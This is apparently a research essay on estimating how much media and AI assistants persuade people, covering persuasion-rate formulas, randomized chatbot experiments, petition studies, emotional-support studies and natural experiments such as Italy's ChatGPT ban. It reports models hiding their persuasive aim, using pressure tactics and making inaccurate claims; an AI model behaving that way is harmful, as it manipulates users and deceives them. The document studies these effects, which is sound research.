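Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996 and had to persuade local cable companies one by one to carry it. Most towns had a single cable company with little room for new channels, so neighbouring towns often got Fox News in different years. By November 2000, about 20% of towns had it. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns, some with the channel and some without. Fox News raised that share by 0.42 percentage points when they compared towns in the same congressional district, and by 0.69 points when they compared towns in the same county.

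Towns that got the channel only after 2000 showed no such shift, and towns that had it by 2000 had not been moving toward the Republicans before the channel existed. But the result depends partly on how much weight large towns get. An earlier draft, which weighted every town equally and included about 550 towns with mixed cable access or doubtful voting data, found no effect. With equal weights and the cleaner data, the district comparison gives 0.14 points, which is not significant, while the county comparison still gives 0.40.

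The formula doesn't apply directly to vote shares, because they leave out people who stay at home. It is easier to count people. In 10,000 adults with the study's average turnout and party support, 5,600 vote, 2,537 of them for the Republican and 3,063 for the Democrat. Getting Fox News on cable adds 1,271 viewers, of whom 949 would not otherwise have voted Republican. Suppose the channel persuades 32 of these, made up of 13 Democrats and 19 nonvoters. The Republican now has 2,569 of 5,619 votes, and his share has risen by the 0.42 points that the study found. As shares of all adults:

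f = (0.2569 − 0.2537) / 0.1271 × 1 / (1 − 0.2537) = 3.4%

The county comparison gives 8.3%. Both figures rest on the assumptions that Fox News persuades Democrats and nonvoters equally easily and that Republicans are no more likely than others to watch.

These rates count anyone who watched in the past week as a viewer. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour makes the audience much smaller and raises the rates to 11.6% and 28.3%. So one study of one channel in one election gives a range of 3% to 28%, and the definition of a viewer accounts for more of that range than the choice between districts and counties.

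#### Later estimates

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used channel numbers as an instrument for viewing. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and cable companies often assigned numbers in the order channels arrived. An extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among people who watched more because of the channel's position. Using a model of viewing and voting, they calculate that removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because the audience roughly doubled and the channel moved to the right. The 2000 figure is close to the 0.26 to 0.36 points that the 2007 study's method gives with better data. The 2008 figure is less certain because it is extrapolated from the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing to an America without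 Fox News on cable.

Martin and Yurukoglu also found that nearly 40% of the places in the 2007 study's control group did have Fox News. Such mistakes shrink both the measured effect on votes and the measured difference in viewing, probably by a similar proportion, so the persuasion rate may be about right even if the effect on votes is too small.

### When exposure is only partly visible

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that the usual formula can give impossible answers. Their example is an experiment by Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, who gave randomly chosen households in Virginia a free subscription to the Washington Post before the 2005 election for governor. Among the 701 people whom Jun and Lee analyse, 34.6% of those offered the Post and 29.6% of the control group said they had voted for the Democrat. The shares who read a newspaper at least several times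 a week were 56.3% and 49.9%. The formula gives:

f = 0.0498 / 0.0641 × 1 / 0.704 = 110%

The error comes from combining figures for two different groups. The first fraction, 78 points, is the effect on compliers, the people who read a newspaper only because of the offer. But the 0.704 is the share of the whole control group who didn't vote Democratic. Among compliers, about 96% would not have voted Democratic without the newspaper, and dividing by 0.96 gives a rate of 81%. This corrected estimate is still very imprecise, with an 80% confidence interval from 12% to 100%.

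For the whole population, the data give only a range for the persuasion rate. The offer won about 5 extra Democratic votes per 100 people, all from the 70 who would not otherwise have voted Democratic, so the rate is at least 5 / 70, or 7%. The upper limit depends on how people who ignored the free newspaper would have voted if they had read it, and how regular readers would have voted if they hadn't, neither of which was observed. In the most extreme case, all of the first group would have voted Democratic and none of the second. Reading would then raise the Democratic share from 11% to 67%, a persuasion rate of 63%.

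If researchers know how many people read and how many voted Democratic, but not how the readers voted, the upper limit rises to 78%. With no data on reading, it is 100%. The lower limit is 7% in all three cases. Better records of exposure can therefore rule out very large effects on the population but can't raise the lower limit. For an assistant, linking each user's conversations to their survey answers would be more informative than having only the totals for each.

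These limits also assume that the subscription affected votes only by getting people to read a newspaper regularly. Someone who already read another newspaper and switched to the Post would violate that assumption, because their vote could change while their recorded exposure stayed the same.

#### Messages that push people both ways

All these calculations assume that the message turns nobody against the side it favours. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) links this assumption to the fact that persuasive messages usually favour one side. But a known slant doesn't guarantee the direction of the effect. In the Virginia experiment, free copies of the right-wing Washington Times also seemed to increase the Democratic vote, though the increase was not statistically significant.

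Suppose that 50 of 100 voters would support a measure anyway. A message wins over 10 of the other 50 but causes 8 supporters to change their minds. Support rises by 2 points, so the usual formula gives a persuasion rate of 2 / 50 = 4%, although the message persuaded 10 / 50 = 20% of the voters who would not otherwise have supported the measure. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, prove that when a message can push people both ways and its average effect is positive, the formula gives a lower bound on the persuasion rate.

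They also define a backward rate, the share of people taking the action after exposure who did so because of the message. Of the 1,271 extra Fox News viewers in the earlier example, about 322 would have voted Republican anyway and 32 did so because of the channel, so the backward rate is 32 / 354 = 9%. An election official estimating how many votes a broadcaster caused needs this figure, while a campaign deciding where to advertise needs the 3.4%.

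### Why published rates are not interchangeable

DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated persuasion rates for many kinds of messages, including these:

| Message | Behaviour | Time covered | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards mailed to voters in New Haven | Voting at all | A few days | 1.0% |
| Visits to voters' homes in New Haven | Voting at all | A few days | 15.6% |
| Expected endorsement of Al Gore by the New York Times | Supporting Gore | A few weeks | 2.0% |
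| Unexpected newspaper endorsement of Gore in Denver | Supporting Gore | A few weeks | 6.5% |
| Independent television in Russia | Voting for parties opposed to Vladimir Putin | 3 months | 7.7% |
| Fox News, at least half an hour a week | Voting Republican | Up to 4 years | 11.6% |
| Free Washington Post | Voting Democratic | 2 months | 19.5% |
| Charity letter with a gift of postcards | Donating | 1 to 3 weeks | 20.6% |

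These rates don't show that postcards are more persuasive than four years of Fox News, because giving once to a charity is a smaller step than changing one's vote. Exposure also means different things in different rows. Nobody recorded who read the mailed cards, so the 1.0% assumes that everyone did and is a minimum. The 15.6% applies only to people the canvassers reached, and Jun and Lee calculate that the rate for the whole population could be as low as 4.3%.

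The same experiment can produce different persuasion rates. For the free Washington Post experiment, DellaVigna and Kaplan report 10.9%, DellaVigna and Gentzkow 19.5%, and Jun and Lee a range of 7% to 63%, because they treat nonvoters or exposure differently. DellaVigna and Gentzkow don't expect the rate to be constant even within one setting, since it depends on the message's quality and people's prior beliefs. The rate is also an average, so doubling the hours of exposure need not double the number of people persuaded.

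### The argument from media to assistants

A simple argument for applying these rates to AI assistants has three premises. Media have persuaded between 1% and 20% of the people who weren't already convinced. Assistants also expose people to political messages. Assistants resemble media in whatever made the media's messages persuasive. If all three hold, an assistant should persuade a similar share of its unconvinced users.

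The first premise is well supported, although the range is wide. The second is true only of some conversations. Fox News had a conservative slant every evening, but an assistant that helps Ana with a tax form gives her no political message, and one that lays out both sides of an issue favours no action. The persuasion rate only makes sense when a message favours something, so the exposed group should be people whose assistant favoured one option, not everyone with an account.

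The third premise is the weakest. Druckman's framework for generalizing findings about persuasion distinguishes the speakers and receivers, the message and medium, the outcome, and the setting. An assistant and a television channel may both affect the same vote, but they differ in most other respects. Experiments with chatbots can measure some effects directly, but researchers still need to generalize from other media for effects that take years or spread through a whole society. Whether those findings carry over to assistants depends on six differences.

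#### One speaker instead of many

A source should have a larger effect on people who rely on it instead of other sources. The Fox News effect was 0.13 to 0.19 points smaller in towns with ten more cable channels, although this may only mean that fewer people there watched Fox News. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, an owner of all three cable news channels could have swung the 2008 vote by 29 points by changing their slant, compared with 16 points for the owner of Fox News alone. An assistant should affect Ana less if she keeps reading two newspapers than if she gives them up. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen people access to an assistant, paying a random subset of them to keep their old sources, and recording which sources people drop.

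#### Replies fitted to the user

A broadcaster has to choose one slant for everybody, and a conservative channel that moves further right loses liberal viewers it might have persuaded. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that by 2008 Fox News was further right than the position that would have won the Republicans the most votes. An assistant can avoid this trade-off by giving each user a different argument, which should increase its effect if all the arguments serve the same goal.

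If the assistant instead agrees with whatever each user already thinks, it may push people in opposite directions. The average effect could be close to zero even if many people changed, as in the example with 10 voters won over and 8 put off. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could randomly assign users to fitted or standard replies and report results separately for people who started on each side.

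#### Contact that the user starts

People who are already changing their minds are more likely to ask an assistant about politics, so use would correlate with changes in political views even if the replies had no influence.

Each reply could also be more effective when users start the conversation, because people ask when they are undecided and paying attention. And unlike television viewers, people who choose an assistant for help with work don't sort themselves by its politics. When Martin and Yurukoglu removed viewers' taste for like-minded news from their model, simulated viewers of all views watched Fox News and the whole simulated population moved to the right. Researchers could isolate the effect of an assistant's replies by randomly varying its answers after users ask a political question. To measure the effect of asking, they would have to encourage a random group of users to ask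 more often.

#### Little sign of what other people do

Social networks show users what their friends like, share and plan to attend. An assistant usually shows none of this, so it should have less effect on violence that depends on believing others approve, and on protests like the ones VK probably helped Russians coordinate. Its effect on private opinion could be larger or smaller, because users don't see other people agreeing with the assistant or friends correcting it.

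This privacy should also make experiments easier to interpret. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, people who switch to a chronological feed still see posts that their friends found through the algorithm and shared. Assistants' replies spread this way less often, although users can still repeat them in conversation. Surveying the friends and families of randomly chosen users would show how much the replies spread. Adding a line to some replies about how many other people hold a view would test how much it matters that users don't normally see this information.

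#### The same model reaching many people

When many people use the same model, its effect on each of them need not be any larger, but their changes become correlated. Suppose each of N equally popular sources shifts its audience's vote by s points in a typical case, to the left or right at random. If ρ is the correlation between the shifts, the typical shift in the national vote is:

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

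With 100 independent newspapers and s = 2, this is 2 × √(1 / 100) = 0.2 points, because most of the slants cancel out. If all 100 repeat the same model's slant, ρ is 1 and the national shift is 2 points. Even a small shift in one direction can matter in a close election. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News moved about 10,800 votes in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush's official margin was 537 votes.

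Randomly assigning users to different companies' models would show whether the models shift users' preferences in the same direction, which an experiment with a single model can't show, however many participants it has.

#### Behaviour that can change overnight

A developer can change an assistant's behaviour for all its users in a day, whereas the news channel MSNBC took years to become openly liberal after changing its strategy around 2006. A persuasion rate measured for an assistant in March may therefore be wrong by April, and all users may shift at once. The possibility of sudden change doesn't make effects larger or smaller on average.

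A change that users don't notice could be especially persuasive. The unexpected endorsement of Gore had three times the persuasion rate of the expected one, which suggests that people discount a slant they know about. But if viewers were learning to discount Fox News, its effect should have shrunk between 2000 and 2004, and it did not.

Jun and Lee describe a study by Ladd and Lenz of several British newspapers that abruptly switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election. Ladd and Lenz compared changes in voting between readers of those newspapers and similar people who didn't read them. Researchers could study an update to an AI assistant in the same way, by surveying its users and users of rival assistants before and after the update. They would also need to record how each version answered political questions.

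## What randomized experiments show about persuasion by AI assistants

In most randomized chatbot experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers told the model to argue for a position. Few people use an assistant that way. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed real political conversations and found that information seeking, writing and document work made up 89.5% of users' messages. Experiments with assistants that only answer questions are a better guide to ordinary use, but there are fewer of them.

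### Chatbots told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told each model which side to argue and which of eight strategies to use. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, opinions moved by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

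In British experiments, conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted people's opinions 41% more than a 200-word text it wrote. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the British experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 3 points. Both studies found little benefit from tailoring arguments to the person. In the British experiments, giving the model information about a participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added only 0.4 points. This may be because the model can already respond to whatever the person says in a conversation.

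A routine update to a developer's training can change a model's persuasiveness more than a large increase in scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Training a model with ten times as much computation added an estimated 1.6 points.

The most effective strategy, giving many facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. This suggests that the conversations worked largely by changing people's beliefs, and that some of those beliefs became less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to invent information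 made it no more persuasive, so falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people.

Opinions about a presidential candidate are harder to move. Before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Science in Poland reported that in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. The researchers instructed the models to stick to facts, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

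In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. Such a shift doesn't necessarily change votes. If 100 committed Trump voters each move from 10 to 14 in their support for Harris, none of them will vote differently. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the British one, said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their stated vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). But some people change their answers between two surveys without any persuasion, so the effect on votes may be smaller than that.

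#### Comparisons with advertisements and between models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertising. In August 2025, the study assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues, college tuition for illegal immigrants or the minimum wage. On tuition, a chatbot raised the share who supported lower in-state fees by 20.3 percentage points compared with a non-political video, while a 30- to 60-second advertisement raised it by 13.5. But the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read, so the advertisement may have been at least as effective per minute.

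Models also outperform skilled people in written debate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with random online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested four newer models on 6,157 people. The models argued against each participant's starting view. The table shows how many percentage points each model moved people toward the side it argued for, compared with a control group.

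| Model | Both instructions | Plain instruction to persuade | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, but Claude also came first and Grok last in most of the separate comparisons. The instruction to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so, which means the British finding about facts doesn't hold for every model. Chen and colleagues also found that conversations were more persuasive when the model suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, but not when it cited more sources and numbers. Persuasion may partly explain the suggestions, since a model may be more likely to suggest action to someone who is already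 changing their mind.

Everyone in the November experiment started out unconvinced and almost every chatbot argued as instructed, so these effects are roughly persuasion rates. Rates of 12% to 19% are similar to those for regular viewers of Fox News and for people who read the Washington Post after receiving it for free. But those studies measured votes after weeks or years of exposure, while Chen and colleagues measured survey answers right after the conversation.

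### From opinions to petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether chatbots can change behaviour as well as opinions. They assigned 14,779 British adults to real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. The models were told to get a signature without revealing that they were trying to persuade. A control group discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling, with a chatbot. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

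In the September 2025 experiment, which had 8,000 responses, the conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the March 2026 experiment, which had 9,950 responses and used models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they raised it by 19.7 points. They also made participants 6.1 points more likely to give a small donation to the organization behind the petition, but raised support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations.

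The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, these estimates are imprecise, and the data are also compatible with true correlations of about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

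Other results make it more likely that the effects on opinions and signatures really differ. Conditions in which people said they had learned more changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment) but won no more signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the techniques, including leading people through small commitments and asking them to imagine regretting inaction.

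Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. If Ana already objects to facial recognition, a chatbot that gets her to plan when she will sign changes her behaviour without changing her preferences. A large effect on behaviour is therefore poor evidence that preferences changed. The influence could still be manipulative in the everyday sense, because the models hid their aim and some of the techniques resemble pressure, as with the agents that steered shoppers toward bad products.

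### Assistants that answer questions

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes experiments in which 2,858 British adults researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, to almost exactly the same extent. The result held for immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, and even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive. Models that make many inaccurate claims when arguing a case therefore don't necessarily mislead people who are looking something up.

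Those results are about beliefs. Two groups can learn the same facts about immigration but come to care about different ones, for example if the chatbot's summary opens with wages and the search results open with border crossings.

BallotBot, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini for California's November 2024 election, answered questions about ballot measures using only the official voter guide. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave 1,463 voters either the bot or the guide itself. People with the bot did 18% better on in-depth questions and were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. When they could choose what to look up, they also spent 80% longer seeking information.

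A week later, the two groups did equally well on a quiz taken without either source. The bot had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties, though the estimates for votes are imprecise, so a modest effect is possible. Because both groups drew on the same official text, the study was a fair test of whether the chatbot format by itself pushes voters in one direction, and the format doesn't seem to push them far.

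#### Assistants with a slant

An assistant can also favour one side while appearing only to inform. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss the defence budget with one of three chatbots. All three ran on GPT-4 Turbo and had the same accurate facts. One stressed values that favour lower spending, such as putting schools and health care first, another stressed values that favour higher spending, and the third was neutral. Compared with the neutral group, people who used a slanted chatbot moved in the direction of its slant.

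This experiment comes closer than most to holding the facts constant, so learning is a less likely explanation. The chatbots probably changed which considerations people had in mind, and an interviewer who reminded everyone of both sides might have reversed the shift. A third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts resisted it and reinforced their positions, as did more than half of liberals who talked to the one favouring increases. An average over all participants would hide this resistance. The sample is selective, because 178 of the 514 recruits dropped out or didn't complete the required conversation.

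Wise and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which partisan models shifted people's opinions and budget choices, even against their own party's position. Recognizing the bias gave little protection. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who saw a model as politically biased were harder to persuade. A slant that users notice may still influence them, though probably less than one they miss.

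Writing assistants could also influence people by supplying words that users adopt. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which an assistant suggested messages to people in heated political conversations. Their conversation partners reported better conversations, and nobody's policy positions changed. That assistant was designed to improve the discussion, so the result is little evidence about the effects of a tool that completes sentences in favour of one party.

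### A month of daily conversations

Most of these experiments measured attitudes, beliefs or actions. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked directly whether people preferred to talk about personal issues with an AI or a human. In a study run with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to daily prompts on personal topics, daily prompts on non-personal topics, or conversations about anything they liked. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices.

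Before and after the experiment, participants chose whom they would want to talk to about personal issues. The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, and no preference, and people could pick several.

| Daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
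| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The share choosing an AI rose by 12.8 points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group, and by 10.7 points more in the open-ended group. Both differences were significant. The share choosing a human fell by 8.8 points more in the personal group, which was significant, and by 3.9 points more in the open-ended group, which was not. The open-ended result is the most relevant to ordinary use, because nobody told that group to discuss their feelings.

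Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the comparison measures the effect of what people talked about, not the effect of having an assistant. Preferences hardly changed in the non-personal group, which suggests using ChatGPT for non-personal conversations has little effect on this preference. But no group spent the month without AI, so Shi and colleagues can't rule out that other events in those weeks hid an effect.

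The groups also differed before the conversations began, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. Dropout is a likely reason. The study enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, after excluding those who missed daily tasks, surveys or conversations. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have dropped out more often when every prompt asked them to confide. The analysis controls for people's initial choice, but those who stayed may also have been more open to changing their minds.

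#### What kind of preference changed?

A new choice of confidant is a derived preference, under the distinction between the two Anas, if it follows from a new belief about who is a good listener. Two shorter experiments by the same researchers suggest that beliefs did change. The researchers asked Americans whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the analysis covers 944 people. After talking to the AI, people rated its emotional support about 1 point higher on a 7-point scale than they had expected.

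When Shi and colleagues asked about the next emotional experience, 70.1% of people who had talked to the AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. They interpret this as evidence that using AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had chosen an AI before the conversation, so most of the gap came from people who talked to a human and then became more likely to choose one. These people had found the stranger less judgmental than they expected. The later question specified a "human stranger", so the before-and-after comparison isn't exact, but the pattern looks more like people learning from experience than like AI having a special appeal.

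In the month-long study, people whose ChatGPT conversations contained more validation of their feelings or expressions of affection were more likely to choose an AI at the end. Affection may have caused the change, but the correlation doesn't establish this, because people with more problems to share also receive more sympathy. Researchers could test it by randomly varying how much affection the assistant expresses while keeping its advice the same. If affection alone shifted people's choices, the assistant would be exploiting a need for closeness, which is less benign than people returning because they have learned that it gives good advice.

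The experiment also measured only what people said they would choose. It did not record whether they confided less in their friends, and it did not survey participants again months later.

### How long the effects last

In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American voters lasted that long. Other effects faded almost entirely. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans talk to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that posed as a supporter of one of the parties. When the chatbot posed as a supporter of the other party who agreed with the participant on an issue, affective polarization fell by 5.3 points compared with when it posed as a like-minded member of the participant's own party. The difference had disappeared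 a month later. An opinion on an obscure policy may last because nothing challenges it, while news and friends remind people every day how they feel about the other party.

A single follow-up isn't enough to predict the effect of repeated conversations. Suppose a conversation moves Ana's opinion by 10 points and 4 remain a month later. Perhaps every shift loses 60% of its size each month. If she has one such conversation a month for a year, she will then be 16.7 points from where she started just after the twelfth. Or perhaps 6 of the 10 points vanish within the month and 4 stay for good, which would put her 11 × 4 + 10 = 54 points away. Repeated arguments probably lose force, so the second figure is unrealistic, but both patterns fit the same follow-up. Asking people again six months after a single conversation would distinguish the two patterns, because almost nothing would remain under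 the first and 4 points would remain under the second.

### Do participants guess the purpose?

People in an experiment may give the answers they think the researchers want. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Someone who has just spent ten minutes hearing the case for Harris may rate her a few points higher out of politeness.

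Some researchers disguise the purpose of their studies. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) told 527 Americans they were collecting data to train AI. People who defended their own view against a chatbot still moved 0.43 standard deviations further toward the other side than those who defended it in an essay. Only 58 people wrote essays of any kind, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Kim and colleagues presented their follow-up survey as an unrelated study. Their effects may have vanished because people's feelings returned to normal, or because participants no longer had a reason to please anyone.

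Politeness can't easily explain the differences between models. Participants assigned to Claude and Grok took the same survey, so they should have felt similar pressure to agree, but Claude's effect was more than 50% larger than Grok's. Giving a campaign a real name and email address is also a lot to do just to be polite, although the petition participants knew they were in a paid study.

### One assigned conversation and years of chosen use

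Randomly assigning people to a chatbot shows the effect of being assigned to it, not the effect of a particular conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who both get a chatbot told to be uncivil. Their conversations will differ because they will respond differently, and their characters may also affect the attitudes the researchers want to measure. Comparing people by what was said in their conversations would therefore bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed.

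Experiments that assign people a single conversation probably overstate the effect of an ordinary one. Participants are paid for their attention, hear only one side, and usually answer the survey minutes later. At home, a user can close the window when the assistant starts on politics, and may hear the opposite case the next day. Both Hackenburg studies warn that it may be hard to keep people engaged in such conversations outside a paid survey.

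But it may understate the effects of years of use. In an experiment, people go back to their usual sources the same day. Over several years, they might drop some of those sources, come to trust the assistant more and ask it about subjects they would once have discussed with friends. The growing preference for confiding in ChatGPT suggests how using an assistant could lead people to use it more.

People who choose an assistant may also respond to it differently. In the shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, people rated the AI as more empathetic than a human only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. A language model's scores of the transcripts showed no difference in how much empathy the AI had offered to people who wanted it and people who didn't. If trust works similarly in politics, the average effect across everyone assigned to a chatbot would understate the effect on willing users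 and overstate it for people who would never ask a chatbot about an election.

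## Bans, outages and staggered releases of AI assistants

The longest experiments that assigned conversations with an assistant lasted weeks, but many people now use one for years. Natural experiments can cover longer periods and ordinary use, and researchers have already studied several involving assistants. They measured programmers' code during a national ban, investors' trading during outages and households' web searches as they adopted the technology. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used a ban, an outage or a release to estimate how an assistant changes its users' political attitudes.

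### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In March 2023, OpenAI found a security flaw that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories. Italy's data protection authority ruled that the company was breaking privacy law, and on 31 March OpenAI cut off users in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that no newspaper had predicted the ban and that the regulator's reasons had nothing to do with the economy. This makes the ban a better natural experiment than Brazil's ban of X, which grew out of a political conflict.

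Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, over four working days before the ban and four after it. On an average day, 23% of them produced any output. The ban changed this share in Italy by an estimated +0.6 percentage points relative to Austria, France and Spain (95% range −0.9 to 2.1), which is consistent with no effect. Output seemed to rise among users with newer accounts, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The ChatGPT of early 2023 may have given beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise. Today's models program far better, so the result is a poor guide to what a ban would do now.

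The ban also removed only one tool, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models, kept working. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's chatbot Bard as another alternative, but according to Bertomeu and colleagues, Bard didn't reach Europe until July. Some Italians seem to have evaded the ban with virtual private networks, though many employers forbid these on office computers.

Bertomeu and colleagues used share prices to study Italy's ChatGPT ban. Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or speed up lost about 9% of their value during the ban relative to less exposed ones, in a comparison that also included similar firms elsewhere in Europe. That is a very large drop for a four-week ban, and prices didn't recover in the two months after the service returned, so investors were probably also reacting to the prospect of stricter regulation. The 9% measures what investors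 expected, and only part of it can reflect what companies lost in April.

Their study of financial analysts during Italy's ChatGPT ban is a better model for research on attitudes. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies. Because both groups followed the same companies, news about those companies can't explain the difference. A study of political attitudes could have compared people in Italy with Italian speakers across the Swiss border who watched the same television. But researchers would have had to start surveying before 31 March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and nobody knew a ban was coming.

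### Outages and investors who trade alike

ChatGPT outages are more common than government bans, and trading data are recorded by the second, so researchers can study even short outages. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines eight major outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average while ChatGPT was down, according to SMU, Cheng's university in Singapore.

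*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines whether the assistant also makes people trade alike, using 21 full outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 stocks, it compares five-minute intervals during an outage with the same minutes of the previous five trading days. During outages, private investors made 6.3% fewer trades, and share prices moved together less. Within an industry, the strongest common pattern in price movements explained 14.1% of the variation during outages, compared with 20.8% at normal times. For the whole market, the figures were 11.4% and 17.0%.

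He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer" that gives many investors similar ideas at once. If so, this is early evidence that a single model can make its users' errors correlated. But He inferred disagreement between investors from prices and trading volume, without observing what anyone believed or asked ChatGPT. ChatGPT users may also be similar people who would trade alike anyway. If they stop trading when the service fails, prices will move together less even if ChatGPT has never changed an opinion. Records of individual accounts, which He didn't have, would help separate these explanations.

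The effective sample is also smaller than the total of about 1.6 million observations, because they come from only 21 outages and one unusual afternoon affects thousands of stocks together.

Some investors will have switched to another assistant during the outages, which would make the estimates too small. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that Lu, Xu and Vulicevic also use outages of Claude and Gemini to study how stocks react to news. Comparing hours when one assistant failed with hours when several failed together would show how much switching affects the estimates.

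Outages are less useful for studying attitudes, because a few hours without an assistant is too short a time to reverse settled opinions. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and found frustration, jokes and anxiety, which are reactions to losing the tool.

### What people stop doing when they adopt an assistant

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed people for much longer. They used records of every web address that a panel of American households visited on desktop computers, and found 2,041 panelists who had adopted an assistant by the end of 2023, meaning they had used one in each of three consecutive weeks. They used later adopters as controls for earlier ones, as in a staggered rollout.

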